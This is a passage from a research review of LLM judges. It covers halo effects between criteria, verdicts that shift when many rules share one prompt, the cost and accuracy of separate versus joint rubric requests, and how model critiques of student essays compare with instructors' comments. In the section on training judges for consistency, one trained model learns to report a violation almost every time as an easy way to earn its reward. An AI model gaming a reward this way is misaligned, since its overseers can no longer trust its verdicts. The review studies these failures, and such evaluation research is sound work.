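Telling the model to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly, and not reliably. Asking it to list the relevant faults first, or to check its own evaluation, did not solve the problem either.

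These models are now old, and more recent studies use different tests. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven model judges assess whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, before and after edits. Some edits changed only the style. Others made the claim broader or more confident, and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the others.

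Neither figure means much alone, because a judge that always returned the same verdict would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the important ones. Both figures also depend on the cut-off Chen and colleagues used to turn the judges' graded scores into verdicts. With a more sensitive cut-off, judges would catch more of the important changes but also react to more harmless ones. Judges were 12 percentage points better at noticing when a claim was broadened, such as from one river basin to all of them, than when it was made more confident.

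*Beyond Scores* (2026) looks for the source of such reactions inside two open judge models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Early layers of both models responded to a damaged word whatever criterion the prompt named. In one model, all types of damage then affected the final score through a similar route in the middle layers. This could explain how a spelling mistake affects an unrelated score, but any judge must detect an error before it can determine whether the error matters. The study kept only examples in which the damage changed the rating, so it does not show how often judges ignore irrelevant errors.

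### Changing the definition but keeping the name

Hu and colleagues also wrote five definitions of each criterion that varied in detail. The shortest definition of fluency covered only whether the text was fluent. A longer one included misspellings, tense errors, repetition and unfamiliar phrases, and another described every score from 1 to 5.

GPT-3.5 reacted to damage in almost the same way under all five. It overreacted to grammatical errors and contradictions even when the prompt contained no criterion. The researchers concluded that the model relied mainly on the criterion's name and on a default standard of quality. The definition mattered more for "non-hallucination", a less familiar term. Shorter definitions made the scores for different criteria more alike, so detail helped somewhat. But it did not stop irrelevant damage from affecting the scores.

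The five definitions differ mainly in detail, so similar results do not necessarily mean that the model ignored them. A stronger test would give a familiar name an unusual meaning. Hu and colleagues came close to this by using definitions from published papers, including some definitions that mixed fluency with grammaticality. These definitions changed people's judgements and had a similar but smaller effect on the models' judgements. If models respond only weakly to unusual definitions, that would matter for UltraFeedback's honesty scale, which defines honesty more narrowly than people usually do.

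### Pairs on which the criteria conflict

If one answer is better in every respect, a judge can ignore the criterion and still pick the right winner. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, therefore collected pairs of answers about images for which people preferred different answers on different criteria. Nine doctoral students rated one criterion at a time, which should limit the halo effect in the human labels. The 25 model judges also received one criterion at a time.

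The best measure here is how often a judge picks the right winner on both of two conflicting criteria. A judge that always prefers the same answer scores 0%, and random guessing scores 25%. The table compares each judge's observed rate with the square of its average accuracy, which is roughly the rate expected if errors on the two criteria were independent.

| Judge | Open-ended answers, observed | Open-ended answers, expected | Reasoning, observed | Reasoning, expected |
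|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 46.9% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| o4-mini | 43.1% | 48.5% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.9% | 48.4% | 55.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 40.5% | 52.3% | 53.4% |

All four judges did better than chance, so they responded to the criterion. On open-ended answers, all four also fell below the expected rate, as they would if a general preference for one answer influenced both verdicts. But the gaps are small, and average accuracy includes pairs without a conflict, which may be easier. Xiong and colleagues also removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, so these rates are probably lower than on ordinary answers.

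A second measure counts a success if the judge's preference differs on at least one pair of conflicting criteria, whether or not its verdicts are right. GPT-5 succeeded on 62.6% of the open-ended conflicts. That is below the 75% a judge would get by guessing at random on three criteria, since three random verdicts all agree a quarter of the time.

### When an overall score matches a criterion better

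*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) studied 140 English essays, nearly all by second-language learners. Eighty trained raters had scored each essay for overall quality and on ten criteria. The researchers kept the 12 raters whose scores were consistent on every scale and adjusted the scores for each rater's strictness. Three models then scored the essays, with a separate prompt for each criterion and another for overall quality.

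The table shows rank correlations with the human scores for three criteria. In each cell, the first figure comes from the prompt for that criterion and the second from the prompt for overall quality.

| Scorer | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.848 / 0.927 | 0.810 / 0.921 | 0.340 / 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 / 0.738 | 0.769 / 0.764 | 0.457 / 0.754 |
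| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.814 / 0.758 | 0.824 / 0.771 | 0.554 / 0.724 |
| One human rater | 0.737 / 0.763 | 0.723 / 0.762 | 0.696 / 0.750 |

GPT-4.1 predicted all three human scores better when the prompt did not tell it to consider the criteria being scored, but Llama predicted complexity and logicality better with the specific prompt. With only 140 essays, differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance, but GPT-4.1's difference on willingness is much too large for that.

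The overall prompt works so well because the human overall ranking is nearly the same as the human ranking on each criterion. It correlated at 0.993 with the ranking for complexity, 0.982 with logicality and 0.976 with willingness. A model that reproduced the overall ranking perfectly would therefore correlate at 0.976 or higher with the human ranking on all three criteria without assessing any of them separately.

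Bannò and colleagues suggest that a halo effect may contribute, but a halo effect in GPT-4.1 would not explain its willingness scores. If the model's general impression of an essay had determined its willingness score, the specific prompt would have ranked the essays much as the overall prompt did and matched the human scores almost as well. The correlation of 0.340 suggests that GPT-4.1 measured something different. It may have recognised eager writers with poor English whom the raters marked down, or it may have judged willingness badly.

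To remove the influence of overall quality, Bannò and colleagues compared each criterion with the same writer's average. They first put the scores on a common scale, with $z_i$ as the score for criterion $i$ and $\mu$ as the essay's average across all ten. The relative weakness is

$$\Delta_i=\mu-z_i.$$

An essay with an average of 1.0 and a logicality score of 0.2 has a relative weakness of 0.8 in logic, even though its logic is better than the average essay's. The researchers counted a weakness if $\Delta_i$ was at least one standard deviation, and a strength if it was at least as far in the other direction. They scored the predictions with $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found) and gives more weight to precision. Flagging every essay would score 12.2 out of 100.

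GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 for weaknesses and 32.0 for strengths, compared with 31.4 and 34.6 for one human rater. The models' answers therefore carried some information about individual criteria, though results ranged from 74.1 for GPT-4.1 on strengths in complexity to 16.4 on weaknesses in willingness. Because the researchers report the best result for each criterion, scores only slightly above 12.2 are hard to distinguish from luck. The average of two human raters beat all three models.

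### Halo effect or qualities that go together?

Good writers often have good grammar and good arguments, so a high correlation between the two scores does not establish a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove this real correlation. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria. A statistical model estimated each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty, and used these estimates to predict every score. For example, the model might predict 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument on an essay, while a judge gives 160 for both. If a judge's scores on different criteria often miss the predictions in the same direction for the same essay, a general impression of the essay is probably affecting them.

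The average correlation between these errors was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The raw scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, so real differences between essays accounted for much of the raw correlation.

Human raters also show a halo effect. On two sets of English essays that trained raters had also scored, the judges' median halo values were 0.19 and 0.37, while the four human values ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. No judge had a higher value than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the values depend heavily on which scores go into the statistical model. In an analysis without the judges, the same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26.

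Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges, and lowered it for five of them. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) similarly reports that separate judgements reduce, but do not remove, the tendency to give different qualities similar scores. Even with separate requests, a judge can still react to the same spelling mistake under every criterion, which is the problem Hu and colleagues found.

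A halo is also stronger evidence of what drives the overall verdict for some models than for others. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis in which criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. If one impression had determined all of DeepSeek's scores, its criterion scores should have predicted its overall verdicts well, unless noise hid the connection.

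Human scores are an imperfect standard for these tests. The raters in the second-language study gave the overall score first, which could have influenced the ten scores that followed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating a chatbot confused an answer's correctness with its depth or how up to date it was. Vague definitions may have contributed, but the confusion persisted after the researchers replaced the criteria with questions.

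The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Halo effect in the judge | Spelling mistakes lower its coherence scores, but not those of people who rate only coherence |
| Real correlation between qualities | Scores rise and fall together across ordinary essays, but damage to one quality lowers only the relevant scores |
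| Halo effect in the human scores | The judge agrees better with people who each rate one criterion than with people who rate them all |
| Vague definitions | People also confuse the criteria, and a more precise definition reduces the confusion for both people and the judge |

One experiment could test all four explanations by damaging grammar and argument separately in the same essays. Different people would rate each criterion, and the judge would score the essays under both vague and precise definitions, with repeat runs to measure noise. Hu and colleagues' results favour the first explanation for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the damage was targeted and annotators checked its effects. The second-language study cannot separate the second explanation from the third, because a real correlation between criteria and a halo effect in human raters would both make the human scores nearly identical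 across criteria.

### Helpfulness and correctness as separate scores

Separate scores for helpfulness and correctness may measure the same thing. In HelpSteer2, people's scores for the two are so similar that a judge could match the correctness labels well by assessing general helpfulness instead.

A judge that assesses correctness as written could also match those labels poorly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent language models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities without written comments. On HelpSteer2's criteria, the four judges agreed with each other (0.66) much more than with the human labels (0.31), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges may share a mistake, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. A rule that ignored the answers matched the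 labels exactly 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the four judges. Another model, Perplexity's Decider, reached 63.1%, but its training data included HelpSteer2 labels, so it may have learned the raters' conventions from them.

Overlap also reduces the benefit of averaging. If two scores have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times that of a single score. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce the error to 71% of a single score's. With the correlations Sunkavalli found in the cheaper judges, it would fall only to 81% when one request covers all the criteria, or 76% with separate requests. Neither figure includes errors that every judge makes, such as a shared preference for long answers.

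Confusion between criteria can lead a student to revise the wrong thing. For example, a well-organised essay with many spelling mistakes might get a low coherence score, and the student might rearrange the paragraphs instead of correcting the spelling.

Developers can test their own templates with two separate edits to the same answer. Under UltraFeedback's definitions, changing a correct date to a wrong one should lower both the truthfulness and helpfulness scores, because helpfulness requires accuracy. Removing useful but optional advice should lower only the helpfulness score. If the truthfulness score also falls by more than it varies between repeat runs, the judge is penalising the omission as if it were a false statement.

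## Does a verdict change when more criteria share the prompt?

If a judge finds that a chatbot's answer breaks a rule when checking that rule alone, it should not find that the same answer breaks no rules when checking a list that includes that rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that judges often fail this requirement, a failure they call multi-rule inconsistency.

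In one example, an exhausted parent asked a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wanted a plain answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot replied that melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gave a typical dose, and added that it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks in the parent's place. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, checked this reply against a rule that permits information but not regulated advice, such as medical advice. It found a violation when that was the only rule in the prompt, because the reply gave dosing figures and a personal recommendation, but found none when the prompt contained 57 rules, including that one.

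### How often judges contradict themselves

The 57 rules come from a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Some restrict dangerous content, while others concern style, such as "Be warm" and "Be curious". Six judges assessed 500 exchanges between users and chatbots. For each exchange, a judge received one request with all the rules and a separate request for each rule. Each time, the judge answered yes, unsure or no to whether the response broke any rule in the prompt.

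Liao and colleagues count yes as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. For a response $s$ and a set of rules $C$, the judge is consistent if

$$Y_C(s)=\max_{c\in C} Y_c(s),$$

where $Y_C$ is its verdict on the whole set and $Y_c$ is its verdict on rule $c$ alone. A single yes in the separate requests therefore requires a yes for the set. If there is no yes but at least one unsure, the set should get unsure. The measure also counts the opposite error, in which the verdict on the set is harsher than every separate verdict.

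The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of responses with two randomly chosen rules and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

Part of this growth comes simply from having more rules on which the two checks can conflict. Suppose each rule has a 2% chance that the separate check finds a violation and the joint check misses it. If the rules are independent, the chance of at least one such conflict is 4% with two rules and 68% with 57. The inconsistency rate can therefore rise steeply even if a longer list has no greater effect on the verdict for any single rule.

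Noise could also inflate the inconsistency rate, because one stray yes among 57 separate verdicts is enough to create a conflict. Liao and colleagues ran every request five times and measured how often two runs of the full-set request disagreed, and how often two combined verdicts from the separate requests disagreed. They used the average of these two rates as a baseline for the inconsistency that noise alone would produce, much as JudgeSense uses repeat agreement. The baseline stayed low and nearly constant as the list of rules grew, while inconsistency climbed. Using the median of the five verdicts for each rule gave almost the same inconsistency rate, so stray verdicts explain little of it.

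To find the direction of the error, the researchers had the judges give a verdict on every rule while seeing the full set, then compared these with the verdicts they gave when they saw each rule alone. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always towards fewer violations. Style rules shifted most, but all six judges also became less likely to find violations of a rule that matters much more for safety, the one against pursuing objectives that nobody gave the model. The verdict on the full set nearly always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts in the same reply, so the judges were not simply combining their verdicts wrongly.

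The more lenient verdicts may be right. The study has no correct answers to check them against, and the separate checks may be too strict. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, 44% of flawless responses would appear to break at least one of the 57 rules. The melatonin reply is also a hard case. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though they do better with overt harms such as violence.

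### Could the other rules justify a different verdict?

Adding criteria to a prompt can sometimes change a verdict for good reason, because one criterion may limit another. Lawyers read a statute as a whole for the same reason. If one rule bans medical advice and another exempts common supplements, a judge that sees only the ban will reach the wrong verdict on advice about those supplements. Requiring the same verdict whether a criterion is judged separately or with others makes sense only if the separate prompt includes any exceptions that apply.

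The main experiment leaves little room for exceptions of this kind, since its rules are mostly a few words long and unranked. But some rules conflict. One requires thoroughness and another concision, so a judge that sees both might excuse a long answer. This may partly explain why style rules shifted so much. It doesn't fit the melatonin case, where the summary of Haiku's reasoning cites no other rule as an exception. With the full list, Haiku again considered whether the dosing information was advice or general information, but reached the opposite conclusion.

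Liao and colleagues also tested a version that used the Model Spec's five-level ranking of rules. Neither developers nor users can override the 20 rules at the top level. Each separate request included the higher-ranking rules as context. Inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two (including Haiku) and did not change significantly for the sixth. Even when the researchers counted missed violations only for the top-level rules, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of responses. A lower-ranking rule cannot justify those misses, although two top-level rules might still conflict.

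Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, added criteria written for unrelated conversations to the prompt. These criteria gave no reason to change a score, but when Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions, only 20% of the answers kept all their scores after the criteria were added.

### One request for each criterion or one for all

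Yu and colleagues also compared separate and joint requests on ordinary rubrics. For HealthBench's medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is lower because a conversation could have up to ten criteria in this test. If each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten will match about 30% of the time. Noise explains little of the disagreement, since repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

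They also measured the shift for each criterion, which the arithmetic above leaves out. On the scientific questions, which the judge scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. So a longer list affects the individual scores more, at least for this judge.

Not all the shifts were towards leniency. In one example, scoring the criteria together raised an answer's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factuality score from 3 to 2. These results may differ from Liao and colleagues' because their judges looked for violations of rules that mostly didn't apply to the response, whereas comprehension and factuality apply to almost any answer.

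Neither comparison shows which method is more accurate. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricEval*, using criteria that check whether a response followed its instructions. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Explains before the verdict? | One criterion per request | Whole checklist in one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 69.0% | 61.0% |
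| Qwen2.5 32B | Yes | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 82.2% | 70.4% |

Separate requests were 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate than joint requests. For GPT-4.1, separate requests without explanations were more accurate than joint requests with them. The advantage varied greatly by type of instruction. For GPT-4.1 with explanations, it was 26 points on conversations with several turns but only 2 points on instructions from a system prompt, which sets a chatbot's general behaviour.

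The benchmark's design probably exaggerates the advantage of separate requests. Pan and colleagues first had four models judge each whole checklist in one request, and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria separately, and where they now agreed, their verdict became the correct answer. The benchmark therefore omits criteria on which the models agreed in a joint request, and takes many of its answers from separate requests. People agreed with 85% of a sample of the answers, so the labels are reasonable, but the gap on an ordinary checklist could be much smaller.

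Yu and colleagues' results on HealthBench are more mixed. They used GPT-4.1's verdicts as a reference, a weaker standard than human labels. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often with separate requests (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often with joint requests (77.3% against 72.9%). Small judges may be more accurate when related criteria appear together, or GPT-4.1 may make some of the same errors as they do.

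Separate requests cost more, but not in proportion to their number. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, judge about 5,000 combinations of response and criterion. Separate requests cost $1.84 and joint requests $1.01, although there were nearly five times as many separate requests. Most of the extra expense comes from sending the same response again with every criterion. For a 1,000-word essay and ten criteria of 30 words each, separate requests contain 10,300 words of essay and criteria, while a joint request contains 1,300. The judge writes ten verdicts either way, and providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Separate requests are therefore relatively more expensive when essays are long and verdicts are short.

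### Why might a longer list change the verdict?

The simplest explanation is that the judge skips some rules. Liao and colleagues saw this when their prompt asked only whether the response broke any rule. Gemma 4 31B usually discussed just the rules that looked most relevant, while Olmo 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes discussed one rule at length and left out the rest. They therefore tried two prompts with more structure. One told the judge to go through every rule before answering, and the other also required a written verdict on each. The table shows how often each judge was inconsistent.

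| Judge | Simple question | Told to check each rule | Required to write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Skipping doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency, because written verdicts didn't remove most of it. They helped three judges, made two worse and left at least 40% of responses inconsistent for every judge. Telling the judges to check each rule made none worse, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

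A judge may also consider every rule but reason less about each. In another example, a chatbot told a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a drunker driver. When the prompt contained only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B discussed at length whether the passenger might be over the legal limit, and found a violation. With all 57 rules in the prompt, it dismissed that rule in two short sentences. Gemma's reasoning about the full set averaged about 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words), or 28 per rule. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest that a checklist increases the judge's "cognitive load", but only as a likely explanation.

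What the judge writes about one criterion may also influence how it judges the next. Yu and colleagues examined attention, a measure of how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text, in Qwen3-14B. While the model analysed the second criterion, 17% of its attention went to its analysis of the first. This fell to 5% after training that made the judge more consistent. These results are consistent with such an influence, but they come from ten examples and don't prove that the drop in attention caused the change in verdicts.

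Another possibility is that the judge forms one impression of the response and fits the individual verdicts to it, much like a halo effect. The summary of Haiku's reasoning about melatonin suggests this, because Haiku concluded that there were no major violations before it went through the 57 rules. But this is only one case, and the summary may not reflect the full reasoning. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng et al., 2025) found that scores on five criteria left about 55% of the variation in judges' overall verdicts unexplained. A general impression could account for some of that, but so could noise or qualities missing from the rubric.

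The judge may also require stronger evidence of a violation when the list is long. A teacher asked to check one essay for plagiarism may suspect that something is wrong with it, and a judge given a single rule may similarly treat the rule as a hint that the text breaks it. On a list of 57, no rule stands out, so a borderline case may pass. This conjecture would explain the leniency, but not the scores that fell in Yu and colleagues' joint requests. One could test it by telling the judge that the single rule was chosen at random from a long list. If the judge then became more lenient, the hint would be a plausible cause.

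### Training the judge and rewriting the rules

Training reduced inconsistency more than prompting did. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the one implied by its own separate verdicts. On new responses, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. After training, 36.4% of the full-set verdicts changed, compared with 3.7% of the separate verdicts. Gemma also wrote more about the rules, averaging 2,200 tokens.

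The same training also made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but afterwards it almost always reported a violation when given the full set. This is an easy way to earn the reward, because most responses probably fail at least one of the 57 separate checks. The method also treats the separate verdicts as the standard, though Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training them to match the full-set verdict would be equally valid.

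Yu and colleagues trained judges to analyse each criterion in a multi-criterion request as they would if it were alone. Agreement between separate and joint scores rose from 77.4% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B on the scientific questions, but did not improve for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. In joint requests on HealthBench, accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-4.1, rose from 72.6% to 75.5% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 77.3% to 73.1% for Qwen3-8B.

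Clarifying the rules can make a judge more consistent without changing the judge itself. Liao and colleagues had one copy of Gemma search for responses on which the rules were ambiguous and another revise the rules to remove the ambiguity. They ran this process ten times and tested the two most promising sets of rules. The revised rules made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of the responses where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on only 4.0% of those where it had been consistent. Both sets added exceptions and stated which rules take priority.

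However, when rules conflict, the first version gives top priority to the user's explicit instructions, while the second gives it to the safety and legal rules. The second also requires the chatbot to refuse any request for personalised medical advice. A judge could therefore excuse the melatonin reply under the first version, because the parent asked for a direct recommendation, but condemn it under the second. Liao and colleagues consider both versions valid readings of the original list and leave the choice to the people who write the rules.

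## How do instructions change what a written critique says?

The number of words two critiques of an essay share does not reliably show whether they give the same advice. Some researchers therefore split a critique into separate points and check whether an instructor made the same ones. Others sort the comments into types, such as praise or correction, and compare how common each type is. Counting individual words can reveal changes in tone that both methods would miss.

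### Matching a model's points with an instructor's

In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) collected 564 drafts by 155 students, mostly from first-year university writing courses, along with instructors' comments on them. They then had five language models comment on the same paragraphs and measured how closely the models' comments matched the instructors'.

The measurement has three steps. First, GPT-5 nano splits all the feedback into points, each about one aspect of the writing. "Lovely opening, but I lost track of who is speaking" would count as two points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then compares every model point with every instructor point on the same paragraph and rates their similarity from 0 to 4. A 4 means they give practically the same feedback, a 2 means they share one important thing (such as the passage they discuss) but differ on another, and a 0 means they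 are unrelated or contradictory. Finally, an algorithm pairs up the points, using each at most once, to maximize the total similarity $\Phi$.

If the model made $n_m$ points and the instructor made $n_t$, then

$$p=\frac{\Phi}{4n_m},\qquad r=\frac{\Phi}{4n_t},\qquad F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

Precision, $p$, falls if the model makes points that the instructor did not, and recall, $r$, falls if it misses points that the instructor made. $F_1$ is high only if both are high.

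Suppose an instructor made two points about a paragraph and the model makes one, which has a similarity of 3 out of 4 to one of the instructor's points and 0 to the other. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/8 and $F_1$ is 0.50. If the model adds four more points, one with a similarity of 1 to the instructor's other point and three with a similarity of 0 to both, recall rises to 4/8 but precision falls to 4/20, so $F_1$ drops to 0.29.

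To check the measure, the researchers had a writing expert rank 60 model critiques by how good they were compared with the instructor's feedback. The rankings correlated with $F_1$ at 0.84. However, the researchers had picked critiques with $F_1$ scores near 0, 0.5 and 1, which are easier to rank than critiques of similar quality. Because the expert used the instructor's feedback as the standard, the check supports $F_1$ as a measure of how closely a critique resembles that feedback, not of how much a student would learn from it.

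None of the 74 combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.4. The best score was 0.391, for Qwen2.5 72B on paragraphs with a single instructor comment. Across all 3,499 paragraphs, the best score was 0.317.

Many of these prompts asked for only one point per paragraph, which limits recall when the instructor made several, but this explains little of the shortfall. The reported precision and recall imply that the instructors made about 5,400 points, so a model that made one perfectly matching point per paragraph would still have a recall of about 0.79.

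### One point or as many as the model likes

The number of points the prompt allowed mattered more than anything else in it. One template asked for the single most important point in a fixed format, while the other set no limit. The one-point template scored higher in 27 of 28 comparisons with the same model and otherwise the same settings. Its average advantage across all 28 was 0.090.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 on all the paragraphs, with the assignment's rubric in the prompt. The categories are a list of feedback types, and the examples are five comments by instructors.

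| Categories in the prompt | Examples in the prompt | Limit | Points made | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One | 3,892 | 0.376 | 0.273 | 0.316 |
| Yes | No | None | 17,739 | 0.089 | 0.294 | 0.136 |
| No | No | One | 3,681 | 0.364 | 0.250 | 0.296 |
| No | No | None | 6,764 | 0.226 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Yes | Yes | One | 3,814 | 0.369 | 0.263 | 0.307 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 4,371 | 0.318 | 0.259 | 0.285 |
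| No | Yes | One | 3,721 | 0.369 | 0.256 | 0.302 |
| No | Yes | None | 5,560 | 0.299 | 0.310 | 0.305 |

Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues highlight the top two rows, where removing the limit cut $F_1$ from 0.316 to 0.136. GPT-5.1 made about five points per paragraph instead of one, but recall rose by only 0.021, so most of the extra points were ones the instructor had not made.

This is also the most extreme case in the table. Without the categories or examples, removing the limit lowered $F_1$ by only 0.043. GPT-5.1 may have treated the list of categories as a checklist, since adding it to the unlimited prompt nearly tripled the number of points. Adding examples as well brought the number back down and more than doubled $F_1$. With examples but no categories, the unlimited prompt scored very slightly higher than the one-point prompt, the only one of the 28 cases in which it did.

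Part of the penalty for extra points comes from how precision is measured. If an instructor wrote one comment on a paragraph, any second point from the AI lowers precision, even if the instructor would have agreed with it but had no time to write it. The researchers defend the penalty by arguing that too many comments overwhelm students. That is a reasonable view of teaching, but no students read the feedback in their experiment.

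The templates also differ in more than the limit. The one without a limit asks for deep, actionable advice in "a few sentences" and suggests mentioning surface errors, so comparing them does not completely isolate the limit's effect.

### Categories, examples and rubrics

In one-point prompts without examples, naming the feedback categories raised $F_1$ by an average of 0.059 without a rubric and 0.035 with one. In prompts with no limit on the number of points, a rubric and no examples, naming the categories lowered $F_1$ for four of the five models. Listing the categories seems to help a model choose one point, but it can also lead a model to write a point for every category.

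Examples raised $F_1$ by about 0.017 on average. The gain was 0.028 with the unlimited template but only 0.005 with the one-point template, which suggests that examples help mainly by showing the model how much to write. Asking three small models to reason step by step had a similar effect. Their $F_1$ was 0.041 higher than with the plain unlimited prompt but 0.056 lower than with the one-point prompt, and the number of points was also between the two.

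Including the rubric made little difference on average. When the prompt also included the one-point template and the categories, the rubric raised $F_1$ by 0.028 for GPT-5.1 and 0.027 for Qwen, but lowered it by 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B and left Mistral 7B almost unchanged. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly cover whether a draft does what the assignment requires, which most drafts already did. The instructors wrote more about how to develop an idea or hold a reader's interest. A rubric written for grading can therefore help with choosing a mark but give little guidance on what to comment on.

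### Comparing the mix of feedback

In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) had six models each write one comment on every paragraph in a set of 1,966 from the same collection of essays. Each paragraph had exactly one instructor comment. A Gemini model then sorted all the comments into seven types, and it agreed with human labels about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other.

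The table shows the shares for first drafts in the composition course, with Gemini 2 Flash working from the basic prompt.

| Type | What the comment does | Instructor | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task constraints | Clarifies what the assignment requires | 29.3% | 10.2% |
| Concepts | Explains an idea needed for the task | 0.8% | 0% |
| Elaboration | Asks for more detail or depth | 23.8% | 53.3% |
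| Clarification | Asks about something unclear | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistakes | Identifies specific errors | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Praise | Encourages without suggesting a change | 26.9% | 0% |
| Other | Fits no type, or several | 0.2% | 0% |

To summarise such differences in one number, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If type $i$ makes up a share $t_i$ of the instructors' comments and $m_i$ of the model's, and $a_i$ is the average of the two shares, then

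$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i t_i\log_2\frac{t_i}{a_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i m_i\log_2\frac{m_i}{a_i}.$$

The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no types. The next table gives the divergence from the instructors' mix across all three courses for a basic prompt, one that also defined the seven types, and one that added examples of each.

| Model | Basic prompt | With categories | With categories and examples |
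|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM | 0.134 | 0.145 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.162 | 0.243 | 0.267 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.178 | 0.224 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 0.188 | 0.268 | 0.238 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.270 | 0.245 | 0.240 |

Naming the feedback types in the prompt moved five of the six models further from the instructors' mix, although the changes were small for Gemini and for LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. One likely reason is that the prompt defined the types without indicating how often the instructors used each one. For example, nothing in the prompt indicated that the models should use "elaboration" less.

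None of Gemini's comments counted as praise under any of the three prompts, but the prompts gave it little reason to praise. All three asked for one "constructive" comment on the most important thing in the paragraph and told Gemini not to list strengths and weaknesses. The coding rules also counted a comment as praise only if it suggested no change. Gemini told one student that a connection was interesting and then asked for a concrete example, and that comment counted as elaboration. The result therefore shows only that Gemini never praised a paragraph without also suggesting a change.

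On the first drafts in the composition course, the formula gives Gemini a divergence of about 0.24, and the missing praise accounts for more than half of it. A model that gave no praise but otherwise matched the instructor's proportions exactly would still have a divergence of about 0.15. A prompt that explicitly allowed the model to praise a paragraph and stop there might therefore bring the model's mix of feedback much closer to the instructor's, but none of the three prompts did this.

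### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Naming categories made the models' points more like the instructors' in one study but made the overall mix of feedback less like theirs in the other. Both can be true, because a model can match the instructors' mix and still put the comments in the wrong places.

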